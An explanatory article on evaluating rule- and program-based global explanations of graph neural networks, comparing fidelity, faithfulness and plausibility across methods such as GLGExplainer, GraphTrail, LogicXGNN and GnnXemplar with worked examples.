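# Testing whether rule and program explanations of graph neural networks reflect the model's reasoning

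## Graph neural networks and explanations written as rules or programs

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for graphs, which are sets of nodes with edges joining some of them. The nodes might be atoms joined by chemical bonds, papers joined by citations, or accounts joined by payments. Developers use GNNs in drug discovery, fraud detection and recommender systems. Like other neural networks, a trained GNN is a large collection of numerical weights, and a person cannot work out from reading them why the model classified one account as fraudulent and another as legitimate. Several research groups have therefore tried to restate what a trained GNN does as a logical rule or a short program, which a person can read and a computer can run. However, a rule can reproduce a network's answers very well and still give the wrong reason for them.

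### Graphs and message passing

Each node usually has features, a list of numbers describing, for example, an atom's type, the words in a paper's abstract, or the age of an account. In node classification, the model learns from some nodes with known classes and assigns a class to each node in a single graph. In graph classification, each example is a whole graph, such as a molecule, and the model assigns it one class, such as "mutagenic".

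Most GNNs compute their answers by message passing. Every node starts with a vector, which is just its own features, and in each round the network combines that vector with those of the node's neighbours to get a new one. In the notation of Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, lightly adapted, one round is

$$h_v^{(l)} = \text{update}\Big(h_v^{(l-1)},\ \text{aggregate}\big\{h_u^{(l-1)} : u \in N(v)\big\}\Big), \qquad h_v^{(0)} = x_v$$

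where $x_v$ holds the features of node $v$, $N(v)$ is the set of its neighbours, and $h_v^{(l)}$ is its embedding, the vector that the network has computed for it after $l$ rounds. The aggregate function must give the same result whatever the order of the neighbours, since a graph has no first or last neighbour. The update function normally contains weights that training adjusts. After the last round, a node classifier turns each embedding into a score for every class. A graph classifier first pools all the node embeddings into one vector, typically by taking their sum, mean or maximum.

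After $L$ rounds, a node's embedding depends only on nodes up to $L$ steps away. In a molecule, that may be a handful of atoms. In a large citation or payment network, as Armgaan, Jain and colleagues (2025) point out in *GNNXEMPLAR*, two steps can include hundreds or thousands of nodes, too many to make sense of in a picture.

GNN designs differ mainly in how they aggregate. *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* (Longa, Azzolin and colleagues, 2022) compares eight of them. Among these, the Graph Isomorphism Network (GIN) adds up the neighbours' vectors, the Graph Convolutional Network (GCN) scales each vector down according to how many neighbours the two nodes have, and the Graph Attention Network computes a separate weight for each neighbour. The difference matters when writing rules because averaging loses the counts that a sum preserves. The average is the same whether one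 neighbour out of one is reported or three out of three, so a network that only averages cannot be counting reports.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Take a graph of accounts in which an edge joins two accounts that have dealt with each other. The only feature is $x_v$, which is 1 if someone has reported account $v$ and 0 if nobody has. The network computes

$$\text{score}(v) = x_v + \sum_{u \in N(v)} x_u - 2.5$$

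and predicts "suspicious" when the score is above zero. It performs one round of message passing. The aggregate function is a plain sum, as in a GIN, and the update function adds the node's own value and subtracts 2.5. A GNN in actual use would have learned its numbers from data and would handle vectors with many entries, but the arithmetic would be of the same kind.

Suppose account P has a report against it and has four neighbours, two of them reported. Its score is 1 + (1 + 1 + 0 + 0) − 2.5 = 0.5, so the network predicts "suspicious". Account Q has no report against it and has five neighbours, two of them reported. Its score is 0 + (1 + 1 + 0 + 0 + 0) − 2.5 = −0.5, so the network predicts "not suspicious". Q's extra neighbour does not affect its score, because unreported neighbours add zero to the sum.

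### From a highlighted subgraph to a rule that runs

A local explanation accounts for one prediction, while a global explanation describes when the model predicts a given class. According to the review *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026), local explanations serve to justify a particular decision, and global ones serve to audit a model before deployment.

Most local methods return a subgraph, a highlighted part of the input. GNNExplainer searches for a small subgraph that shares as much information as possible with the prediction. For account P, a good highlight would cover P and its two reported neighbours. That highlight would be correct, but it wouldn't show whether two reports would have been enough, or whether any other three would have had the same effect.

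Account Q is harder to explain by highlighting, because its prediction depends on the absence of a third report, which can't be highlighted. Longa and colleagues faced the same problem with a test dataset called Infection, where a healthy node belongs to one class if an infected node can reach it in one or two steps and to another class if none can. For a node that no infection reaches, they took the correct explanation to be a highlight of every path of up to two steps leading to it, since the network has to check them all.

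Highlights also do a poor job of explaining how combinations of features determine a prediction. *Global Explainability of GNNs via Logic Combination of Learned Concepts* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2022) introduces a dataset of random graphs with up to three planted shapes (a house, a grid and a wheel). A graph is positive if it contains exactly two of the three. Highlighting a house and a grid is a reasonable explanation of one positive graph, but it doesn't show that adding a wheel would make the graph negative. A logical formula can state the full condition. The paper's method, GLGExplainer, produces formulas by grouping similar local explanations and combining the groups with "and", "or" and "not".

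A rule here is an explanation that anyone can run on a node or graph to get true or false for a class. Its elementary conditions are called predicates. Examples from Armgaan and colleagues are that a node has at least three neighbours, that its "age" feature exceeds 30, or that more than 60% of its immediate neighbours belong to a given class. They have a language model write each rule as a Python function and then translate the function into English. Geng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LOGICXGNN*, use formal logic instead. For a toy network of their own, they get the rule that a graph belongs to class 1 if some node in it has exactly two neighbours, and to class 0 otherwise. In *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs*, Cavalcante and Rocha (2026) start from local explanations. For each node they find a minimal set of feature values that is enough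 to keep the predicted class, train decision trees on those sets, and extract global rules from the trees. Formulas and code can be tested in much the same way, as long as they run.

Global explanations do not have to be rules. XGNN, an older method, generates an artificial typical graph for each class, but that graph cannot be run on a new input to predict its class.

For the reported-accounts network, here are two candidate global rules for the class "suspicious". Rule A requires at least three reported accounts among the node and its neighbours. Rule B requires at least three neighbours. As programs they take a line each:

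```python
def rule_a(v):
    return x[v] + sum(x[u] for u in neighbours[v]) >= 3

def rule_b(v):
    return len(neighbours[v]) >= 3
```

### The true label, the output and the computation

To check whether a rule is right, we can compare it with the true label, the model's output or the model's computation. The true label is what the model is supposed to predict, in this example whether the account really is fraudulent. The output is what the model does predict. The computation is which inputs the model uses and what it does with them to produce that output.

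Suppose that investigators later establish that P and Q are both fraudulent.

| Account | Reported? | Neighbours (reported) | True label | Network's output | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | yes | 4 (2) | suspicious | suspicious | true | true |
| Q | no | 5 (2) | suspicious | not suspicious | false | true |

Rule B classifies account Q correctly but doesn't match the network's prediction, while Rule A reproduces the network's mistake. Someone who wants to catch fraud might prefer Rule B on this evidence, but someone who wants to know how the network behaves should prefer Rule A.

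Account P shows that a rule can match the network's output without matching its computation. Both rules agree with the network on P, but the network's formula does not use the number of neighbours. If P loses its two unreported neighbours, Rule B becomes false while the network's score stays at 0.5.

Armgaan and colleagues found a real case of this kind in Questions, a graph of about 49,000 users whom the model classifies as active or inactive. In the data, inactive users connect mainly to active ones. The rule for the inactive class instead described inactive users connecting to each other, yet the explanation as a whole agreed with the network on 92% of test nodes. To find out why, the researchers drew the surroundings of inactive users with the true labels and again with the network's predictions, and saw that the network had labelled the neighbours inactive too. The rule therefore matched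 the network's predictions but not the true labels, which exposed a systematic error in the network. The researchers conclude that the network has learned a false pattern, probably because the two classes are so unequal in size.

That last step, from output to computation, is less secure than the rest. The language model that wrote the rules received summaries listing the classes the network had predicted for each node's neighbours. The network takes features and edges as input, so a rule about predicted classes relates some of its outputs to others without showing which features produced them.

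Evaluations can also confuse what determines the label with what the model computes. Many benchmarks come with a "ground-truth" explanation, the pattern that determines the true label, and score a method by how much of that pattern it recovers. Agarwal, Queen and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks*, object that several patterns may lead to the same correct label. In MUTAG, a dataset of molecules, a carbon ring with either an NH₂ or an NO₂ group counts as a valid reason to label a molecule mutagenic. A trained GNN may use one of these patterns or something else entirely. If it uses something else, an accurate explanation would score poorly.

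### Fidelity, faithfulness and plausibility

Three terms correspond roughly to these different ways of being right. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) sets them out for language-processing models, in a form that carries over well to GNNs.

Fidelity applies to explanations that can make decisions themselves, such as rules. It is the share of examples on which the rule gives the same answer as the model, regardless of the true labels. For one class, rule and model agree on an example if both assign it to the class or neither does. On accounts P and Q alone, Rule A has a fidelity of 100% and Rule B 50%. Rule A has 100% fidelity on any graph, because a sum of zeros and ones is a whole number, and a whole number exceeds 2.5 exactly when it is at least 3. Precision and recall, which are usually reported with fidelity, separate a rule's false alarms from its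 misses.

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process by which the model reached its prediction. Rule A also does well on this criterion, since it adds up the same quantities as the network and applies an equivalent threshold, while Rule B does badly. This is easy to see in a one-line network, but no one can simply read a trained GNN's reasoning off its weights. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on the same problem in language models, describes how researchers instead use indirect tests that rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness. The usual tests for GNNs measure sufficiency, which is whether the prediction stays the same when something outside the explanation changes, and necessity, which is whether the prediction changes when the explanation itself does. Azzolin and colleagues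 (2025) showed that an explanation can score high on one such test and very low on another. Jacovi and Goldberg propose asking how faithful an explanation is, for which models and on which inputs, rather than whether it is faithful. That seems sensible, since any explanation shorter than the model leaves something out.

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation looks to people. Rule B might seem reasonable to a fraud investigator, since an account with many connections has more opportunities for fraud. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. In that case, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome. They also argue that human judgement should not be used to measure faithfulness, because people who could tell whether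 an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need one. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *GNN Explanations that Do Not Explain and How to Find Them*, studied graph neural networks that output a highlighted subgraph along with each prediction. They found that such a network can stay accurate while its highlights have nothing to do with how it infers the label. They could also train networks to produce highlights close to what a person would expect while relying on other attributes.

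Papers use all three words inconsistently, and "fidelity" is the one most likely to mislead. In work on highlighted subgraphs, it usually refers to an experiment on the input. Longa and colleagues use it for the match between the prediction on the full graph and the prediction on the highlighted part. *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni, 2026) uses "deletion fidelity" for the change in the model's output as the most important edges are removed. Deleting the edges from account P to its two reported neighbours takes the score from 0.5 to −1.5, a change of 2. This figure is not comparable to Rule A's 100%, because it measures a change in the network's score for a single account and doesn't involve a rule.

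The meaning of "faithfulness" also varies between papers. In *BAGEL* (2022), a benchmark for GNN explanations, it means that an explanation alone can replicate the model's behaviour, so it concerns outputs. In *Graph Additive Models disentangling feature, topology, and interactions* (2026), it follows from the model's design, because the contributions listed in the explanation add up exactly to the score. *From Nodes to Narratives* (2025) defines fidelity as how well an explainer "reproduces the GNN model's logic in its predictions", which could refer to the output or the computation. GNN researchers mostly measure plausibility as overlap with an annotated pattern, without asking people to judge the explanations. *BAGEL* defines plausibility as a property of the network, namely how close its decision process comes to human reasons.

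A paper sometimes defines faithfulness one way but measures something else. Armgaan and colleagues require explanations to be faithful, meaning that they accurately reflect the model's decision-making, but they report fidelity, precision and recall, all of which compare the rule with the network's predictions. They acknowledge this gap when discussing limitations, noting that their method has access only to the network's embeddings and that a detailed account of how the network reaches a decision "remains out of reach".

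## Choosing what a rule may refer to and making it run on real graphs

Rule A describes the reported-accounts network correctly because it can count reports. A method whose rules could mention only the number of neighbours could never find Rule A, and might return something like Rule B instead. So the first decision is the vocabulary, the set of predicates that a rule may use.

For a trained GNN, nobody knows in advance which predicates a rule should use. Predicates about the embeddings are closest to what the network computes, but most readers can't interpret "dimension 7 exceeds 0.18". Several methods compromise by writing a formula over abstract symbols and then linking each symbol to a pattern that people can find in real input graphs. This second step is called grounding, and a formula that looked good before grounding may look much worse afterwards.

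### Clusters of highlighted subgraphs

Azzolin and colleagues' GLGExplainer first runs an existing local explainer, PGExplainer, which weights every edge of a graph by its importance to the prediction. It drops the edges below a threshold and treats each remaining connected piece as one local explanation. A second, small GNN turns each piece into a vector of ten numbers, and training pulls these vectors towards a few learned points called prototypes. Pieces that share a nearest prototype form a concept. Each graph is then represented as a list of yes-or-no values, one per concept, recording whether any of its pieces belongs to that concept.

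Another network learns to reproduce the original GNN's predictions from these lists, and its truth table gives the formula. Each list that the network assigns to a class becomes a clause whose terms are joined by "and", and the clauses for that class are joined by "or". On Mutagenicity, a set of 4,337 molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations, two concepts were enough. One concept contains NO₂ groups and the other contains everything else, and the formula for the mutagenic class reduces to "contains NO₂".

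Running that formula on a new molecule requires the local explainer, the second GNN and the prototypes. A reader has only one picture per concept, showing the piece closest to the prototype, and will naturally look for that picture in the molecule. This gives the same answer as the formula only if the pieces in a cluster look alike. In BAMultiShapes, a dataset of random graphs with planted houses, grids and wheels, one cluster held all the pieces containing at least two shapes, so no single picture could represent it.

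In *GraphTrail* (2024), Armgaan, Dalmia and colleagues measured how much this matters by replacing each cluster with its representative subgraph and searching for that subgraph in the test graphs. Fidelity fell from 62% to 53% on Mutagenicity and from 48% to zero on BAMultiShapes. Azzolin and colleagues had reported much higher fidelity before grounding, 81% and 96%, but they measured it for the network that yields the formula, not for the formula itself. Armgaan and colleagues attribute the Mutagenicity gap partly to PGExplainer's published code, which left out training molecules without the expected NO₂ or NH₂ groups.

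### Computation trees

GraphTrail's rules refer to computation trees, which follow the network's message passing. Each node's tree has that node at the root, its neighbours below it, their neighbours below them, and so on for as many levels as the network has rounds. A node appears again whenever a path returns to it. Two nodes with identical trees always get identical embeddings, so a graph of 30 nodes is equivalent, for the network, to a collection of 30 trees. This reduces the candidate predicates from all possible subgraphs to at most one tree per node.

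GraphTrail ranks the trees by Shapley value, a measure from game theory. A tree's Shapley value is the average improvement it brings when it joins different selections of the other trees. Improvement here means that the network predicts the true labels better when only the selected trees contribute to the graph's embedding. The highest-ranked trees become predicates. A search procedure called symbolic regression then combines them using "and", "or", "not" and "exclusive or" to find a formula that rarely disagrees with the network's predictions. The search penalizes longer formulas. On Mutagenicity, the formulas had a fidelity of 72%, compared with 55% when the researchers picked the trees at random.

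Trees are hard to read, so GraphTrail shows the most frequent neighbourhood that produces each one. However, different neighbourhoods can produce the same tree. In a ring of three identical atoms and in a ring of six, every atom has two neighbours, each of which has two neighbours, so the trees match at any depth and a message-passing network cannot tell the atoms apart. Replacing the six-atom ring with the triangle in a formula's illustration would not change the formula's fidelity, but a chemist would read the two pictures very differently. Armgaan and colleagues call this a dilemma between readability and faithfulness to the computation.

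Searching for the picture as a subgraph can also return too many matches. An atom with exactly two neighbours has a different tree from an atom with three, but a search for "an atom joined to two others" finds both.

Exact trees also make some simple rules very long. Account P's tree has a reported root, two reported neighbours and two unreported ones. Adding another unreported neighbour changes P's tree but not its score. Rule A would need a separate predicate for every combination of reported and unreported neighbours if it were written over exact trees.

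### Neighbourhood shapes with a threshold

Geng and colleagues designed LogicXGNN so that each predicate includes something visible in the graph. A predicate has two parts, the shape of a node's neighbourhood and a yes-or-no value computed from the node's embedding. For the shape, they use Weisfeiler–Lehman hashing, which ignores all features and gives neighbourhoods with the same connections the same short code. For the embedding, they train a decision tree to predict the network's output from the embeddings of whole graphs, then apply the tree's dimensions and thresholds to the embeddings of individual nodes.

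Geng and colleagues' worked example has five small graphs. Every node has two features: its degree (number of neighbours) and a type, A or B. A network with one round of message passing averages the node embeddings to get the graph's embedding, and it classifies all five graphs correctly. The decision tree needs only one dimension of the graph's embedding, with a threshold of 0.18. In their drawing, the four nodes of the first graph have the values 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 on that dimension. Their average, 0.125, is below the threshold.

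Combining each node's shape with whether its own value reaches 0.18 gives six predicates:

- p1: degree 1, below the threshold
- p2: degree 1, at or above it
- p3: degree 2, at or above it
- p4: degree 3, below it
- p5: degree 4, at or above it
- p6: degree 4, below it

A predicate holds for a graph if it holds for at least one of the graph's nodes.

| Graph | Degrees of its nodes | Average value | Predicates that hold | Class |
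|---|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | 3, 1, 1, 1 | 0.125 | p1, p2, p4 | 0 |
| G2 | 4, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.12 | p1, p5 | 0 |
| G3 | 3, 3, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.117 | p1, p2, p4 | 0 |
| G4 | 3, 2, 2, 1 | 0.295 | p1, p3, p4 | 1 |
| G5 | 4, 2, 2, 1, 1 | 0.272 | p1, p2, p3, p6 | 1 |

Only p3 holds for both graphs in class 1 and for no graph in class 0. A second decision tree, which takes the predicates as input, therefore needs only one split. It predicts class 1 if p3 holds and class 0 otherwise.

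The last step is to ground the embedding half of each predicate. Both p1 and p2 describe a node with one neighbour, so a further decision tree separates them by input features, with p1 nodes being of type A and p2 nodes of type B. p3 needs no such tree, because every degree-2 node in the five graphs is above the threshold. It therefore means having exactly two neighbours, and the split on p3 becomes the degree-2 rule.

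Five graphs are too few to show that the network responds to degree 2 itself. The degrees in the table imply that every degree-2 node in G4 and G5 is part of a triangle, so "contains a triangle" fits the data equally well. The two rules give different results for a chain of three nodes, which has a degree-2 node but no triangle. The example treats a node's shape as its number of neighbours, but the paper's general definition also includes edges between those neighbours. Under that definition, the code in p3 would stand for the triangle.

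Grounded predicates from real data are less tidy. One from BBBP, a set of molecules labelled by whether they cross the blood–brain barrier, holds in two cases. In the first, the atom at a certain position is oxygen and at least one bond in a marked group joins carbon to oxygen. In the second, that atom is not oxygen, at least two of the marked bonds join carbon to oxygen, and none joins carbon to nitrogen.

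### Code over a summary of the neighbourhood

The same groups of atoms turn up in thousands of molecules, but in a citation network where each paper has more than a thousand word features, hardly any two neighbourhoods are identical. Armgaan and colleagues therefore designed their later method, GnnXemplar, to search for repetition among the embeddings.

For each training node, GnnXemplar finds the *k* nodes with the closest embeddings among those the network puts in the same class. It then turns the relation around. The reverse *k*-nearest neighbours of a node *v* are all the nodes that count *v* among their own *k* nearest, and a node with many of them is typical of a crowd. The method picks a small set of such nodes, called exemplars, that together represent as much of the training set as possible. For a set $A$ of exemplars, the quantity to maximise is

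$$\Pi(A) = \frac{\left|\bigcup_{v \in A} \text{Rev-}k\text{-NN}(v)\right|}{|V_{tr}|}$$

where $V_{tr}$ is the set of training nodes. Finding the best set is computationally intractable, so GnnXemplar adds one node at a time, always the one that brings in the most nodes not yet represented. A node with many followers is passed over if an earlier exemplar already has most of them. This procedure reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage.

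Comparing all pairs of nodes would take too long on a large graph, so the method can estimate each node's share of followers from a random sample. Armgaan and colleagues derive a bound under which a sample of about 775 nodes is enough to estimate a node's share to within 0.1 with 95% confidence, whatever the size of the graph.

A language model then writes a Python function for each exemplar, which should return true for the nodes that the exemplar represents and false for others, and revises the function when it fails. The function's input is a summary of the node containing its features, the share of nodes at each distance that the network assigns to each class, and, for each feature, the average difference between the exemplar and the nodes at each distance. The rule for a class is true if any of its exemplars' functions returns true. For the "Neural Networks" class in a citation dataset,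 the rule checks for terms such as "backpropagation" and for neighbours that are also neural-network papers.

A summary can leave out information the network uses. If it gives proportions but not the number of neighbours, it loses counts, just as a network that averages does. No function of such a summary could reproduce the reported-accounts network, however well the language model wrote the function.

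### Scoring the rule that users see

GLGExplainer and GraphTrail originally scored formulas over clusters or trees, but they showed users subgraphs. Geng and colleagues argue that the score should apply to what users see, and propose data-grounded fidelity:

$$Fid_D = \frac{\sum_{G} w_{y(G)} \cdot \mathbb{1}\big[\hat{y}(G) = y(G)\big]}{\sum_{G} w_{y(G)}}$$

The sums run over the test graphs. $y(G)$ is the network's prediction, $\hat{y}(G)$ is the prediction of the grounded rules, and $w$ is a weight that stops a large class from dominating the score. The term in the middle is 1 if the two predictions agree and 0 otherwise. If each class has its own rule, the rules make a prediction only when exactly one is true. A graph that satisfies no rule, or more than one, counts as an error. Azzolin and colleagues had already treated such cases as errors when they compared formulas with the true labels.

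The table shows average percentage fidelity over three runs, before and after grounding. For LogicXGNN, it shows only the grounded figure. The IMDB dataset represents each film as a graph of actors who appear together, with no node features.

| Dataset | GLGExplainer | GraphTrail | LogicXGNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenicity | 62.2 → 39.0 | 73.9 → 65.9 | 81.4 |
| BBBP | 52.5 → no rules | 97.2 → 50.0 | 85.3 |
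| IMDB | 53.5 → 0.0 | 66.7 → 35.4 | 74.2 |

GraphTrail's 50% on BBBP is the score a rule gets if it is never true, so it isn't evidence of partial success. According to Geng and colleagues, GraphTrail produces a rule for only one of the two classes and assigns every other graph to the remaining class. None of its BBBP subgraphs occurs in the dataset, so every molecule is assigned to the remaining class. The score weights the two classes equally. If the network puts 300 test molecules in the remaining class and 100 in the other, each molecule counts for 1/300 in the first and 1/100 in the second. The rule then scores 300 × 1/300 = 1 out of a possible 2, or 50%. The result doesn't depend on the class sizes, which explains why the paper reports exactly 50.00%, with no variation between runs, for all four GNN designs tested.

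GLGExplainer's score of 0% on IMDB may also come from rules that match nothing. It has one rule for each class, and a graph that matches neither rule counts as an error. Rules that match nothing can therefore score 0% or 50%, depending on whether there is a default class. GraphTrail's 35.4% on IMDB is lower than the 50% it would get if its rules matched nothing and every graph went to the default class.

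Two further measures help to detect empty rules. Validity is the share of the explanation's subgraphs that occur in the dataset. Coverage is the share of a class that the rules still predict correctly after the removal of all invalid subgraphs. (Cavalcante and Rocha use "coverage" for something else, the fraction of test nodes on which a rule fires.) Geng and colleagues report both for the two molecular datasets:

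| Method | Coverage, Mutagenicity (class 0 / class 1) | Coverage, BBBP (class 0 / class 1) | Validity, Mutagenicity | Validity, BBBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLGExplainer | 6.1 / 75.0 | no rules | 100 | no rules |
| GraphTrail | 0.0 / 78.5 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 61.9 | 0.0 |
| LogicXGNN | 80.1 / 82.6 | 47.9 / 98.2 | 100 | 100 |

All of GLGExplainer's subgraphs on Mutagenicity are valid, but its grounded fidelity is only 39%. One reason is that a subgraph in the rule for one class is contained in a subgraph in the rule for the other, so a molecule with the larger subgraph can satisfy both rules.

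The paper contradicts itself about GraphTrail on Mutagenicity. Its introduction says that none of the explanation subgraphs is chemically valid or matches the dataset, but its results table gives a validity of 61.9%. The coverage figures support the table, because GraphTrail's valid subgraphs cover 78.5% of class 1. The introduction's description fits BBBP, where validity is zero. It might also refer to a single small rule drawn for illustration, but it is not a reliable statement about GraphTrail on Mutagenicity. The introduction also gives GraphTrail's fidelity before grounding as 66%, but fidelity is 73.9% before grounding and 66% after.

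Some of GraphTrail's invalid subgraphs come from a bug. The code that turns trees back into subgraphs relies on two lists of nodes being in the same order, which a comment in the code marks as incorrect. Geng and colleagues report that GraphTrail's developers acknowledged the problem and had redrawn the subgraphs by hand for publication. The developers also pointed out that the bug doesn't affect their own fidelity figures, which they compute on trees. However, anyone who applies the published subgraphs to a new molecule is using something the developers never scored. A low grounded score for GraphTrail also partly reflects this fixable bug rather than the choice of trees as a vocabulary.

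The comparison favours LogicXGNN in other ways too. Its predicates can match through general grounding rules, while each concept in the older methods has to match one particular subgraph. Geng and colleagues also report LogicXGNN's best result across several decision-tree depths. The BBBP figures are hard to reconcile. With all subgraphs valid and both classes counting equally, LogicXGNN's fidelity should be close to the average of its two coverage figures, 73%, but the reported figure is 85.3%. Perhaps coverage refers to true classes and fidelity to predicted ones, or perhaps the classes are not weighted equally after all. LogicXGNN probably grounds its rules better than the other two methods, but the size of its lead on BBBP is uncertain.

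### Leaving out the network's mistakes

LogicXGNN collects its predicates from all the training graphs but combines them into rules using only the graphs that the network classified correctly. On those graphs the network's output matches the true label, so they cannot show whether a rule describes the network or the labels. In the reported-accounts example, the network classifies P correctly and Q incorrectly. Q is therefore left out, and without it Rule B fits the evidence as well as Rule A does.

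GLGExplainer's results on BAMultiShapes show how such a filter could hide a model's mistakes. A graph with all three shapes belongs to class 0, but Azzolin and colleagues found that their network had misclassified every such graph in the training set. GLGExplainer's formula therefore put this combination in class 1. If the method had used only correctly classified graphs, it would have had no examples of the combination and so no evidence of the mistake.

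Geng and colleagues count LogicXGNN's recovery of the rule behind the BAMultiShapes labels as a success. But their network classifies only 80.5% of the test graphs correctly, so a rule that predicted every label correctly would differ from the network's predictions on about a fifth of them. LogicXGNN's fidelity on this dataset is 82.7%.

Some evidence indicates that the filter does less harm than this suggests. On BBBP, LogicXGNN's rules match the network's predictions 85.3% of the time and the true labels 78.1% of the time. On NCI1, another set of molecules, the figures are 73.8% and 63.6%. The rules therefore reproduce some of the network's errors, probably because the thresholds in the predicates come from the network's embeddings. On IMDB, however, the two figures are identical.

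GraphTrail has a related weakness, since it ranks trees by how much they help the network predict the true labels. A tree that pushes the network towards wrong answers will tend to rank low and drop out of the vocabulary. GLGExplainer and GnnXemplar fit their rules to the network's predictions, whether or not these are correct. That is better for explaining a model, because users often want an explanation to help them find the model's mistakes.

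### Matching the vocabulary to the graph

Motifs, which are small recurring subgraphs, suit small graphs with discrete labels. In a molecule, for example, a program can check for a motif by matching atom types exactly, and a chemist can recognise the motif in a drawing. Motifs work less well with continuous features, because two nodes are almost never exactly equal, and on large graphs, where searching for a subgraph can be extremely slow.

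Armgaan and colleagues tried older methods on eight node-classification datasets by cutting out each node's neighbourhood and treating it as a separate graph. GLGExplainer ran out of memory on three datasets, produced no formula on another three, and reached only 22% and 30% fidelity on the other two. GNNInterpreter, which generates typical subgraphs for each class, was unusable on five because its subgraphs can only be matched when features are discrete or absent. GnnXemplar's fidelity was between 78% and 93%.

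LogicXGNN can handle continuous features by averaging them over nodes in equivalent positions and learning thresholds, but its predicates still depend on the shape of the neighbourhood, which seems to suit citation networks poorly. On Cora, Cavalcante and Rocha reached 90.7% fidelity with 77 rules derived from feature values, while LogicXGNN reached 78.6% with 318. On PubMed, their method reached 99.9% with 31 rules and LogicXGNN 69.7% with 153. On BAShapes, a synthetic dataset where planted shapes determine the class, both methods had perfect fidelity, and LogicXGNN used four rules while theirs used six. These tests used the simplified kind of GNN that Cavalcante and Rocha's method is designed for, so the margins may differ for other GNNs.

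For large graphs with rich features, a summary is usually the more practical vocabulary, provided that it contains the quantities the network could be using. These depend partly on the network's aggregate function, since a rule for a network that sums needs counts, while proportions may be enough for one that averages. Counts also matter for motifs. GLGExplainer and GraphTrail record whether a pattern is present but not how often it occurs, so neither can express "at least three nitro groups" unless a single pattern includes all three.

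## Scoring a rule for precision and recall on held-out examples

Once a rule runs on real graphs, we can count how often it agrees with the network. The result depends heavily on which examples we use. The same rule for the same network can have a precision of 0.96 on one set of nodes and 0.19 on another.

### The procedure

1. Fix the model. Stop training and save the weights, since a rule for one version may not fit the next.
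2. Run the model on every example and record its predictions. These are the target, and the true labels play no part.
3. Split the examples into three sets: one for writing the rule, one for revising it, and a held-out set that stays untouched until the rule is final.
4. Run the final rule on the held-out set.
5. For each class, count how often rule and model agree or disagree, and compute the scores from the counts.

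Cavalcante and Rocha justify step 2 by pointing out that when the target is the model's prediction, any disagreement is a fault in the rule and not in the model. The choice of target can change the score a lot. In Armgaan and colleagues' experiments with GnnXemplar, the network for Amazon-ratings sorts products into five bands by average review score and gets only 46% of them right. A rule that matched the network perfectly would therefore score only 46% against the true labels.

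Step 3 guards against overfitting. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) likewise require that text descriptions of single neurons be evaluated on separate data from that used to generate them. Azzolin and colleagues used a validation set to choose the number of clusters for GLGExplainer, then reported both training and test scores. On a hospital dataset, where the network distinguishes doctors from nurses by their contacts, fidelity fell from 0.89 on training graphs to 0.85 on test graphs.

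A held-out set can lack the most interesting cases. The BAMultiShapes test set has no graph with all three shapes, the combination that the network got wrong in training. GLGExplainer's formula would therefore have had the same test score even if it had missed that mistake.

It is also better to hold out nodes that the network itself did not train on. A network can memorise its training nodes, and a rule's agreement with memorised answers poorly predicts its agreement with the network's answers on new nodes.

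Now suppose that the reported-accounts graph has grown, and that the held-out set contains 200 accounts, of which the network labels 100 suspicious. Rule B, which requires at least three neighbours, gives these counts:

| | Network: suspicious | Network: not suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| Rule B true | 94 true positives (TP) | 4 false positives (FP) |
| Rule B false | 6 false negatives (FN) | 96 true negatives (TN) |

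The scores are

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} = \frac{94}{98} \approx 0.96, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} = \frac{94}{100} = 0.94,$$

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{TP+TN}{TP+FP+FN+TN} = \frac{190}{200} = 0.95, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN} = \frac{188}{198} \approx 0.95.$$

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is low if either of them is low.

Rule B scores this well without using any reports. This can happen in any graph where accounts with three or more neighbours usually have reports around them.

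### Rules that are too broad or too narrow

Precision and recall each miss one kind of error. Oikarinen and colleagues show this with six pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a neuron in an image network that responds only to the three pets. The description "animal" fits every picture that activates the neuron, so its recall is perfect, but it also fits the three that don't, so its precision is 0.5. "Dog" has perfect precision but a recall of 0.67, because it leaves out the cat. The arithmetic is the same for a GNN rule, with the network's prediction in place of the neuron's activation.

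Oikarinen and colleagues devised two tests for scoring metrics. One randomly deletes half of the positive labels from a correct description, and the other adds surplus positive labels. A reliable metric's score should fall in both tests. Only five of the 18 metrics they tried passed, including F1. Accuracy, which corresponds to fidelity for a single class, failed.

When a class is rare, fidelity can stay high even if the rule has poor precision or recall. Suppose the network assigns 100 of 10,000 nodes to the class. A rule that finds only 50 of them, with no false positives, has a recall of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67, but its fidelity is 99.5%. A rule that finds all 100 but also includes 100 other nodes has a precision of 0.5 and the same F1, and its fidelity is still 99%.

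### GnnXemplar's results on eight datasets

Armgaan and colleagues ran GnnXemplar's rules on the test nodes of eight datasets and compared them with the network's predictions:

| Dataset | Classes | Fidelity | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAGCora (citations) | 7 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Citeseer (citations) | 6 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| WikiCS (Wikipedia articles) | 10 | 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
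| ogbn-arxiv (citations) | 40 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Amazon-ratings (products) | 5 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
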